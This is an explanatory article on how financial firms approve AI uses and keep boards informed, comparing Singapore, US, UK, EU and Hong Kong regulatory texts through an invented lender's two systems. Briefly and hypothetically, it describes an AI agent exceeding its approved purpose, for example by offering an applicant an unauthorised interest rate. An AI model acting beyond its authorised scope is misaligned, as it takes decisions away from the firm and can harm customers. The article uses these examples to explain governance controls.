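# Internal approval and board awareness of AI-driven decisions in financial firms

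## What are internal approval, board awareness and accountability?

Banks, insurers and investment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, which insurance claims to pay and which payments to stop as fraud. Financial supervisors expect somebody with proper authority inside the firm to approve such use, and they expect senior management and the board of directors to know about it. An early and compact statement of both expectations comes from Singapore. In November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, released fourteen principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, or FEAT for short. Three of them concern internal accountability:

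- An appropriate internal authority approves the use of AI in decision-making.
- The firm is accountable for the AI models it buys as well as for those it builds.
- The firm proactively raises awareness of its AI use among management and the board.

MAS developed the principles with the industry, and its announcement, carried by the news site Mondo Visione, presented them as a benchmark and guide. They are not legally binding. They cover the use of AI and data analytics in decisions about financial products and services, according to *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. PwC's guide *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018), published the following month, reproduces all fourteen principles and treats them as a rough blueprint for rules that might be some years away. MAS has since moved on to more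 detailed guidelines on AI risk, but the three short sentences on internal accountability are still a good introduction to the subject because each phrase adds something to their meaning.

An approving authority is a person or committee with the power to permit, limit or refuse a use of AI. A committee that hears about a use but cannot refuse it is not an approving authority. FEAT does not name the office that should hold this power. The ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report from the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives the wording as "an appropriate internal authority", so each firm has to decide who is appropriate. That depends partly on materiality, meaning how much harm the use could do to the firm or its customers. PwC says firms should scale their governance to the materiality of the decisions. A department head might reasonably approve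 a tool that sorts internal email, while a system that refuses people loans needs someone more senior. It also depends on independence, so a sales manager whose bonus rises with loan volume is a poor choice as sole approver of a system that speeds up lending. Because the authority is internal, a supplier's certificate or a supervisor's silence does not replace the firm's own decision.

Accountability is the duty to give reasons for a decision, correct errors and bear the consequences. FEAT extends this duty to models from outside the firm. A contract may let the firm recover money from a supplier whose model went wrong, but the firm still answers to the customer and the supervisor. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) likewise says that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or large language models, according to *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a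 summary of FCA guidance by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

The principle on awareness makes the people who know about an AI system responsible for reporting it upwards before anyone asks. If the board first learns of the system from a newspaper, that suggests they did not do so. Board awareness means knowing where the firm uses AI, what could go wrong and how well the controls work. This is different from approval. The board of a large bank could not approve every use of AI and does not need to, but it does set the firm's risk appetite, the kinds and amounts of risk the firm will accept. It can hardly do that for AI without knowing which AI systems the firm uses.

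### Accountability to customers

Two separate FEAT principles on external accountability give customers channels to ask about, appeal and request reviews of AI-driven decisions that affect them. The reviewer must consider relevant extra information that the customer supplies and the firm can verify. A slide deck from Télécom Paris (2021) distinguishes internal accountability, which is owed to management and the board, from external accountability, which is owed to data subjects, the people whose data the system processes. PwC noted that the external principles left several points open, including what kind of channel a firm must offer, how thorough a review must be and what would justify an appeal.

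A firm can do well on one kind of accountability and badly on the other. Its committee may approve a lending system after careful study, while a refused applicant finds nobody who can reopen the case. Or its complaints team may correct a series of wrong refusals but never tell the board that they all happened because the system misreads the income of self-employed people. The two kinds depend on each other in practice, because complaints are one of the few ways a firm learns of errors its own tests missed.

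### Predictive models, generative models and agents

Consider an invented consumer lender that receives 200,000 loan applications a year, or about 800 every working day. It uses two AI systems.

System A is a predictive model, in this case a statistical model that scores loan applications. Its developers fitted it to records of past loans. It takes a fixed set of facts about the applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The same facts always give the same estimate. The lender can also check the estimates against what happens. If System A gave 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 of them should default. If 120 do, something is wrong with the model or the economy has changed. This is a real test of the model, although it leaves out the applicants whom the lender refused, because the lender cannot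 observe whether they would have repaid.

System B is a large language model, a type of generative model (one that produces text, code or other content). It builds text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. The lender gives it the applicant's payslips, bank statements and correspondence. System B summarises them, drafts the credit memo that a loan officer reads, and drafts the letter to the customer. There is no single correct memo to score the draft against. A memo can be fluent and accurate in nearly every line and still leave out a second mortgage. Two runs on the same documents may produce different wording, and sometimes different content. System B will give reasons for a sentence if the lender asks, but they may have little to do with what actually produced it.

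An agent is a generative model with tools and permissions that let it take actions. It carries out a step, receives the result and selects the next step. System B as described is not an agent, because it only produces drafts. It would become one if the lender let it email applicants for missing payslips, order credit reports or enter a refusal in the loan system. The difference matters to an approver because a reader can catch a mistake in a draft before it takes effect, but an agent's action has already happened by the time anyone reads about it. How much freedom an agent has depends on the permissions the firm grants.

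Delegation of this kind is not entirely new. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), an article on a legal directory's site, summarises a November 2026 speech by Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Hall spoke of a "new age of delegation" but argued that firms have always had to worry about whether those acting for them pursue the firm's aims. The article also covers a joint statement by four UK regulators on personal agents, which act on a user's behalf. The regulators say that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the legal responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

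Both of the lender's systems lead to AI-driven decisions, meaning decisions that an AI system makes itself or that a person makes relying substantially on its output. System A clearly qualifies if it refuses everyone below a cut-off score. System B is a less obvious case if a loan officer signs every refusal after reading only its memo. The officer formally makes the decision, but everything the officer knows about the applicant came through the generative model. A firm that counted only fully automatic decisions would leave System B out of its approval process.

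### Approving a model, a use case or a single decision

People in financial firms use the word "approval" for three different acts, and confusion between them causes real trouble.

Approving a model means judging that it is soundly engineered. For System A, approval depends on validation, in which people who did not build the model would check its data, its method and the accuracy of its past scores.

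Approval of a use case is permission to use one system for one defined purpose. The lender might want to use System A's scores to refuse weak applications automatically, to set interest rates, or to choose which existing customers to offer a larger loan. The model is the same in each case, but the harm from an error differs. A wrong score in a marketing campaign wastes some postage, while one in automatic refusal denies a creditworthy person a loan. Because a sound model can have an unacceptable use, firms usually approve each use case separately. Under FEAT's wording, too, the authority approves the use of AI in decision-making rather than the technology as such. The firm records its systems, with their purposes, owners, ratings and approvals, in a register called an inventory.

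The loan officer approves a single decision by signing one applicant's refusal. Practitioners call it a human in the loop when a person must approve each action before it happens. This is expensive at the lender's volume, since five minutes for each of 200,000 applications comes to nearly 17,000 hours a year, the work of about ten full-time staff. Five minutes is also not long to read a file. And the officer judges only whether one applicant is a poor risk, not whether System A treats applicants fairly as a group.

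Approval of System B depends largely on the use case. A lender that rents a language model from a supplier usually cannot inspect how the supplier built it, and may use the same model for a dozen other purposes, from coding to meeting notes. A blanket approval of the model would give the board almost no information about its use in credit memos.

### Who does what inside the firm

The business owner is the person who wants the system and gains from it, here the head of consumer lending. The owner states the system's purpose, applies for approval and answers for its day-to-day performance. The risk function, which is separate from the business, sets the standards, arranges validation and provides effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the competence, independence and standing to change the outcome. Internal audit later checks whether the whole process works as the firm's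 policy describes. Auditors do not approve systems, because they would then be auditing their own decisions.

Senior management, the executives who run the firm, decide on the most material uses of AI, either directly or through a committee. They also fund the controls and settle disputes when the business wants to proceed and the risk function objects. The board sets the risk appetite and oversees how the executives manage AI by questioning them and checking their answers, but it does not manage AI itself.

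Firms organise approval and accountability for AI in different ways, and the FCA does not prescribe one arrangement. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal commentary on guidance of 19 October 2026, advises that the FCA will expect a firm to explain who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them and for the firm's AI strategy. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found firms that had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for raising them or for challenging a decision. Some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve use cases.

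The opposite complaint, that the risk function holds things up, appears in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which records discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants said that risk functions' caution delayed deployment, but disagreed about whether it was excessive. The caution came partly from a shortage of people who understand the technology and partly from a wish to prove to supervisors that everything was in order. The shortage of expertise is more worrying, because a reviewer who does not understand a system can delay it but cannot provide effective challenge.

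### How much AI UK firms use

The fullest recent figures for one country come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 respondents, 105 answered the full survey, and most of the detailed findings rest on those 105. Of all respondents, 86% used AI. This is in line with the Cambridge Judge Business School's worldwide study, the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), in which 81% of financial firms were adopting AI at some level.

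Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported. Third parties supplied 39% of all systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. 80% of firms were deploying agents and another 14% planned to within a year, but the agents mostly recommended actions to people who then decided. Only 2% of firms, or about two of the 105, reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than one in ten let agents approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, or planned to. The invented lender is therefore fairly typical in using System B to draft rather than to decide.

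The Bank and the FCA ran an earlier survey in 2024. The 2024 figures below come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Generative share | 17% of use cases (foundation models) | 56% of systems (generative AI) |
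| Third-party share of all AI | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of highly material AI | 35% | 53% |
| Highly material share of all AI | 16% | 7% |

Legal 500 warns that the comparison needs care because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) reports that the regulators invited all firms to take part, so the results describe the firms that answered and not the whole sector. The generative AI row is the least reliable because its measure changed. In 2024 it counted foundation models, large general-purpose models that firms adapt to many tasks, as a share of use cases. In 2026 it counted generative AI as a share of systems. The growth is surely real, but the figures don't establish an exact tripling. Shares of systems are also weighted towards the biggest users, because ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems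 reported and 62% of the highly material ones. In the last row, the highly material share fell by more than half, yet Wraight reports that the number of such systems rose, so the approving authorities had more of them to deal with than before. The share fell because firms added many minor systems.

Most firms have formally assigned responsibility for AI. In 2026, 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central governance or model-risk forum. Business leaders and executives were typically responsible for the systems and their outputs. Lewis Silkin (2024) reported that 84% of firms in the 2024 survey had an accountable person for their AI framework, which is a different measure from the 84% in 2026. Executive leadership was accountable at 72% of firms in 2024, often alongside others, and many firms named three or more accountable people or bodies.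 Shared accountability can work when each person answers for a distinct part, but without that division, each can reasonably assume that someone else is overseeing the system.

Firms' understanding of AI lags behind their formal arrangements. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that nearly half of the firms using AI in 2024 said they only partly understood it. In the 2026 survey, much of the weakness was in third-party systems. Deep technical understanding was relied on by 77% of firms for systems they had built themselves, but by only 24% for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. Firms' most common governance difficulty, named by 54%, was applying model-risk principles to vendors' models. FEAT made firms accountable for bought models in 2018, when most of the AI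 in finance was closer to System A. More than half of the highly material systems in the UK survey now come from outside the firm, and the approving authority is least able to see how these work.

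## What do financial regulators require?

FEAT gave firms a voluntary benchmark in 2018. Financial regulators have since written longer texts about how firms should control their models or AI. They agree on many points, including that a firm remains responsible for the systems it uses and should reserve its strictest controls for the uses that could do the most harm. The texts differ much more in legal force. The EU has a statute with fines, while US agencies have told banks that they will not criticize them solely for departing from the agencies' guidance on models.

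The seven texts that matter most here are the guidelines on AI risk from MAS in Singapore; the model risk guidance of the three US federal banking agencies; a framework for bank examiners from one of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC); a statement on model risk from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA); the EU's AI Act; an opinion from the EU insurance authority EIOPA; and a circular from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA).

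| Text | Who approves | What the board does | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: MAS guidelines, 2026 | The firm chooses the forum and records approved uses | Oversees AI risk with senior management, sets risk appetite, reviews policies | Supervisory expectations, in phases from October 2027 |
| US: model risk guidance, April 2026 | The bank sets roles in its own policies | Depends on the bank's own governance | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI and agents |
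| US: OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | The bank may set approval points over a system's life | May name accountable executives and receive reports | A resource for examiners; no new duties for banks |
| UK: PRA statement SS1/23 | Committees or individuals named in the bank's policy | Approves the framework and risk appetite, challenges the most material models | Supervisory expectations for banks with approved capital models |
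| EU: AI Act | No named internal approver; compulsory assessments before use | No separate duty for the board | Law, with fines |
| EU: EIOPA opinion, 2025 | The insurer assigns responsibilities | Answers for the insurer's overall use of AI | Addressed to national supervisors; no new law |
| Hong Kong: HKMA circular, 2024 | A suitable committee considers the effect on customers | Stays accountable, with senior management, for all decisions driven by generative AI | Supervisory guidance for banks |

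These regulators generally let each firm choose who gives approval. That is sensible because a ten-person broker and a global bank cannot use the same kind of committee. But it makes supervision harder, since supervisors have to judge whether the person who signed off had the power to refuse.

### Singapore

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, so they cover generative models and agents.

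The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, describes the earlier sections as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the later ones as covering life cycle controls and capabilities. A firm therefore needs working board oversight, an inventory of its AI systems and a way of rating them by the first date. By the second, it also needs proper testing, monitoring and human oversight, along with the staff and technology to run them. The order is logical, because a firm can't decide how strictly to test its systems until it knows which ones it has. But in late 2027 a firm could be on schedule without having tested the systems in its inventory to the new standard.

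The board and senior management should set a clear risk appetite, policies and procedures for AI. They should also review those policies regularly and set up internal reporting for incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The AI inventory should show each system's approved modes of use, its training data and the people accountable for it. This puts FEAT's principle on approval into practice. If an examiner finds a system operating outside its approved modes of use, the firm failed either to seek approval for that use or to enforce the system's limits.

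FEAT's principle on bought models also remains, in stronger form. If a firm cannot bring the risks of a supplier's AI within its risk appetite, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. If a supplier will not explain how its language model works, the obvious response for a lender is not to use the model in decisions to refuse loans.

#### What firms asked for, and what changed

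MAS had consulted on a draft from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. MAS's announcement of the draft, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), already promised expectations proportionate to each firm's size, activities and risks. Respondents expressed "strong support" for this approach, according to The Business Times. ASIFMA (2026), the trade association for Asia's securities industry, strongly supported MAS's aim of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting consumers and stability.

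Respondents' questions were mostly practical. They asked whether they could use their existing governance structures, how to manage AI embedded in other products, and when basic policies would be enough. Embedded AI is hard to inventory. A bank may find that a software update has added a language model to a document-management product it bought years ago, although nobody at the bank applied to use one.

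The final text appears looser than the draft on governance structures. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore*, a legal commentary on the draft, describes a proposal for dedicated cross-functional oversight at firms with material exposure to AI risk. Under the final version, a firm may use its existing structures if they provide adequate oversight and coordination across functions. MAS says that firms need not create a dedicated AI committee solely to meet this expectation. A bank could therefore send AI use cases to its existing model risk committee. This would avoid extra meetings, but the committee may include no one who has examined a language model, in which case its oversight might not meet MAS's condition of adequacy.

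Mondaq reports that MAS first proposed a single 12-month transition period. Firms still have 12 months for oversight and inventories, but now have 24 for the controls that cost the most to build.

MAS also clarified that basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential or client information into an AI tool, are enough when poor performance by the AI is unlikely to have a material adverse impact on the firm, its customers or other stakeholders. The Straits Times gives the examples of drafting and proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing materials. According to Mondaq, the draft had instead distinguished between firms that use AI as an integrated part of their business processes and firms that do not. Harm is the better test because a deeply integrated tool can be harmless, and a single employee could do real damage by pasting loan files into a chatbot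 that isn't integrated at all.

The exemption depends on the likely effect of poor performance, so a firm should not assume it covers all of its marketing. An AI-made picture for a brochure is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an AI-written sentence that gives the wrong interest rate might mislead thousands of customers.

MAS's guidelines have less legal force than its notices, which are binding. According to MAS's general explanation of its regulatory instruments, breaching guidelines is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but how well a firm observes them can affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk. Firms still have a strong reason to comply, because a poor assessment brings closer supervision. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents.

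### The United States: model risk guidance from 2011 to 2026

US regulators started with guidance on models in general, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued jointly in April 2011. Bankers know this guidance on model risk management by the Federal Reserve's label, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The 2011 text defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and it made "effective challenge" the guiding principle for controlling models. Banks were to document how they developed each model, have independent people validate it, keep an inventory, and review every model at least once a year. The board and senior management were to establish the framework for this work, though the board could delegate its execution. SR 11-7 was only guidance, but examiners used it so consistently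 that large banks came to treat it much like a rule.

The approach fits the hypothetical lender's System A, the credit score, but fits System B poorly because System B produces a credit memo, which is not a quantitative estimate.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve issued its version as SR 26-2. The cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), emphasises an approach suited to each bank's size, complexity and model risk. The OCC issued its version as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), in which it also withdrew its handbook on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

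The agencies kept much of the old guidance, including validation, monitoring, clear roles and checks on vendors' products, but narrowed its scope. They now define a model as a "complex" quantitative method, which excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software without statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk.

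They also added that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This applies to ordinary predictive models too. If an examiner finds that a bank has never validated its equivalent of System A, the examiner cannot criticise the bank simply for departing from the guidance. The examiner would need another ground, such as unsafe lending or a breach of fair-lending law, and these are easier to establish after the model has done harm than before.

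### The exclusion of generative AI and agents

The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies withdrew the 2011 text at the same time. For more than six months, until the OCC published its examiner framework in November, US banks had no federal model risk text meant for the systems they were adopting fastest.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the agencies as signalling that the technology changes too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical. Guidance written in early 2023, for example, would have dealt mainly with chatbots and might have missed agents entirely. Validation in the tradition of SR 11-7 also assumes a stable model whose estimates a bank can compare with outcomes, but the supplier of a rented language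 model may change it between tests. If examiners had required this method for language models, banks might have produced long validation reports that established very little, or delayed adopting useful and fairly safe tools.

The opposing view is that the agencies gave no guidance where banks most needed it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers must resolve many concerns themselves, especially about AI agents. It cites a finding by MIT and the broker Gallagher Re that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The growth figure is weak evidence because few people used generative AI in 2021, so almost any number of lawsuits in 2025 would have produced a large percentage increase. The insurance gaps are more relevant, because a bank without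 cover bears the whole cost of a mistake.

The exclusion also depends on a system's technology, which can give odd results. If System A and System B each wrongly led the lender to refuse a loan, the harm to the applicant would be the same. Yet the April guidance covers System A, which is easier to test, and excludes System B. The exclusion might also give a bank a reason to describe a borderline system as generative.

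Neither side believes that the exclusion freed banks from responsibility. Stanley argues that banks must still deal with the risks of these systems. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure that AI systems operate safely. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three agencies were asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and how they could shut an agent down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The agencies declined to comment. If the report is right, a bank could face detailed questions on a subject for which its regulators had given it no written guidance.

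Excluding generative AI from the old framework therefore seems easier to defend than providing no alternative. Regulators could have published a short list of the questions examiners were already asking without tying anyone to a particular technology.

In April the agencies also said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative AI and agents. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The FDIC has published a different request, about its examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC wants to know how examiners can distinguish unsafe adoption of technology from properly controlled experiments. That request touches on AI but does not cover how a bank should validate a language model. FedScoop also reports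 that Senator Elizabeth Warren had urged the three agencies to rescind recent policies that curb examiners' enforcement powers, arguing that the curbs leave banks more exposed to cyber threats. Her argument applies more widely, because relying on examiners in place of detailed guidance works only if they can make a bank act on what they find.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", or SI. The OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that SI refers to the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities. The term, which comes from Executive Order 14434, therefore covers even an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about branch opening hours. The name is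 misleading because "superintelligence" elsewhere usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. The OCC also discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of SI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, and it leaves other models under the April guidance. The framework covers only the banks the OCC supervises, which are national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI.

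#### Six pillars

The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars:

- **Purpose:** the actions that the system or agent may carry out.
- **Risk:** the consequences if its output or action is not fit for purpose.
- **Control:** the measures that may prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions.
- **Oversight:** who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use.
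- **Resilience:** the bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from failures while its critical business continues.
- **Assurance:** the evidence that the controls still work.

The pillar on purpose does the most to set clear limits on an approval. Mayer Brown reports that a bank may write down, in testable terms, what a system is and is not designed to do. An agent's action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, the lender might allow an agent to email applicants for missing payslips, and the agent might also offer one of them a lower interest rate. That rate might be fair, but nobody authorised the agent to offer it, and the next rate it offers might not be fair.

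The OCC suggests, but does not require, practices for internal approval and board oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that governance may include a complete inventory and approval authority at "meaningful lifecycle gates", where a bank decides whether a system may move to its next stage. The board and senior management may establish a separate risk appetite for super intelligence (SI), identify accountable executives and owners for use cases, and receive information on material uses. The OCC tells examiners not to treat SI as its own category of risk, because an AI error in lending is already a credit risk or a compliance risk. As a result, a board could receive separate credit, compliance and operations reports, each mentioning one minor AI problem, and never learn that all three problems came from the same supplier's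 model.

#### Four tiers

The framework also has an illustrative method for sorting use cases into four tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), a system in Tier 4, the lowest, exposes no customer or financial data and a human controls its use. A system in Tier 1, the most critical, has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and both SI-assisted underwriting and agent-initiated customer communications in Tier 2.

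Technical sophistication matters little to the rating. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The tier for the lender's System B, a language model, likewise depends on its use. If it polishes internal memos that contain no customer data, it probably belongs in Tier 4. If it drafts credit memos for a loan officer, it resembles SI-assisted underwriting, which is in Tier 2. If the lender let it refuse applicants in real time, it would move to Tier 1. The tiers therefore give a bank another reason to approve each use case separately.

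According to The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC's framework has no mandatory scoring method and does not attach fixed controls to each tier. So two banks could reasonably place the same AI use in different tiers, or apply different controls within the same tier.

#### How much the framework binds banks

The OCC's AI examiner framework does not formally bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that departing from the framework is not in itself grounds for a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must correct a problem.

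The law firms nevertheless advise their clients to read the framework closely, and they are probably right. An examiner who has it will tend to ask about purpose statements, inventories and shutdown procedures, and a bank with good answers will have an easier examination. Existing law also still applies. If a bank's chatbot misstates a fee, the bank may have broken consumer protection law whether or not it followed the framework. Crowell & Moring adds that errors in handling money-laundering alerts could breach the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

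System A makes credit decisions at high volume, much like the OCC's example of a critical use. As a predictive model, however, it stays mainly under the April guidance, which calls for thorough validation but states that banks will not be criticised for skipping it.

### The United Kingdom

UK regulators apply existing rules on consumer protection, governance, outsourcing and operational resilience to AI in finance, and have not written a separate rulebook for it. The FCA explains how these rules apply to AI in its October 2026 guidance. Named senior managers are also personally responsible for their areas.

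The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024, is the main text on models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. A bank's policy should set out how it approves models and changes to them, including which committees or individuals have the authority to do so. The board should approve the bank's framework for model risk, set its appetite for that risk, challenge the outputs of the most material models, and understand those models' limitations. Challenging outputs is more demanding than receiving reports, because a director cannot challenge a credit model's output without some idea of when the model is likely to go wrong.

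The PRA defines a model more broadly than the US agencies do. SS1/23 covers qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, whereas the US definition requires quantitative estimates. System B's credit memo is a qualitative output, so a UK bank would find it hard to argue that System B falls outside SS1/23 because it produces text. The PRA's definition covers generative models without naming them, which is a point in favour of technology-neutral drafting. But validators then have the difficult task of applying principles they learned on credit scores to generated text.

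SS1/23 applies only to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, which is a narrower scope than its definition suggests. It excludes insurers and many smaller banks. If the invented lender operated in Britain without that permission, it would mainly have to follow the FCA's broader rules on how firms treat customers and run their business.

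SS1/23 is a supervisory statement, so it sets out what the PRA expects, and a bank that falls short of it has not automatically broken a rule. But if a bank falls well short, the PRA can act under its binding rules on governance and risk control. That makes SS1/23 considerably stronger in practice than the current US guidance, even though neither is a statute.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes two uses of AI in finance as high-risk. The first is assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, though systems for detecting financial fraud are excluded from this category. The second is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not classed as high-risk.

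Under the Act, the duties on these systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

The duties fall on providers and deployers. The provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, must manage risks, control data quality, prepare technical documentation and check that the system conforms to the Act before anyone uses it. The deployer, which uses the system in its business, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. It must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A bank that builds System A for its own lending would have both sets of duties.

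Before first use, a deployer in the credit or life and health insurance categories must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The assessment covers who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what the firm will do if something goes wrong, including how customers can complain. The deployer then notifies the authority. The assessment is the closest the Act comes to requiring internal approval. The firm must answer the questions a good internal approver would ask, but the Act does not say who inside the firm must be satisfied with the answers, nor does it give the board a separate duty. The EU's existing banking and insurance law covers those matters, and the Act allows financial firms to meet some of its quality management and monitoring requirements through their existing governance rules.

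Because the categories depend on use, the Act covers a language model that assesses creditworthiness just as it covers a statistical score. System B is a harder case because it only drafts memos. The Act exempts systems that only carry out preparatory tasks, unless they profile individuals, and evaluating an applicant's financial situation in a memo looks a lot like profiling. A careful bank would probably treat System B as high-risk, especially if its loan officers read little besides its memos.

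The Act is the only one of the seven texts that sets its own fines. Fines for breaching its duties on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for a large firm the limit is the higher of the two.

EIOPA's opinion of August 2025 covers AI systems in insurance that the EU's AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as those used to price car insurance or handle claims. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors and based it on existing insurance law. Under the opinion, insurers should address fairness, data, record-keeping, explainability, human oversight and security in proportion to the risk. The insurer's board is responsible for the overall use of AI and should know enough about where the insurer uses it and what could go wrong. An insurer can't be fined for breaching the opinion, but its supervisor may rely on the opinion when applying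 laws that do carry penalties.

### Hong Kong

The HKMA addressed generative AI earlier than most of its peers, issuing a circular in August 2024 on consumer protection in banks' use of the technology. The circular extended the HKMA's 2019 principles for AI and big data. Under the circular, the board and senior management remain accountable for all decisions and processes that generative AI drives. Before deployment, they should make sure that a suitable committee has considered the possible effect on customers, and they should define the scope of customer-facing uses to keep the technology from spreading into unintended areas.

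Under the circular, a bank should keep a human in the loop during the early stage of a customer-facing use to check that the output is accurate and not misleading. Customers should be able, as far as practicable, to opt out of generative AI or ask for a human to step in. Where a bank cannot offer an opt-out, it should let customers request a review of the decision.

The circular is supervisory guidance, so it carries no fines, and it applies only to banks. But it refutes one of the arguments for the US exclusion, because the HKMA wrote usable guidance on generative AI in 2024 while the technology was changing quickly. It did so by concentrating on who is accountable and what customers can ask for, which do not go out of date when a supplier releases a new model. The instruction to keep a human in the loop at an early stage may not last as well, because a bank still has to decide when that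 stage is over and whether its reviewers were catching any errors.

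## How does an internal approval work, step by step?

Project MindForge, a group of firms led by MAS, produced one of the more detailed guides to designing an approval process. FF News reports that 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners developed its toolkit for managing AI risk. The participants include the banks DBS and HSBC and suppliers such as Google Cloud and Nvidia, according to Fintech News Singapore. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) reports that MAS announced the toolkit on 20 March 2026.

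The main part of the toolkit is an "operationalisation" handbook for the staff who run the process. Linklaters also describes a companion handbook for executives and a set of case studies about individual firms. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, the operationalisation handbook starts with governance structures and oversight roles, then covers how to identify, rate and record AI, and finally controls throughout a system's life. The case studies come from the participating firms, so they are good evidence that a practice is workable but weaker evidence that it prevents harm, because firms rarely volunteer accounts of their own failures.

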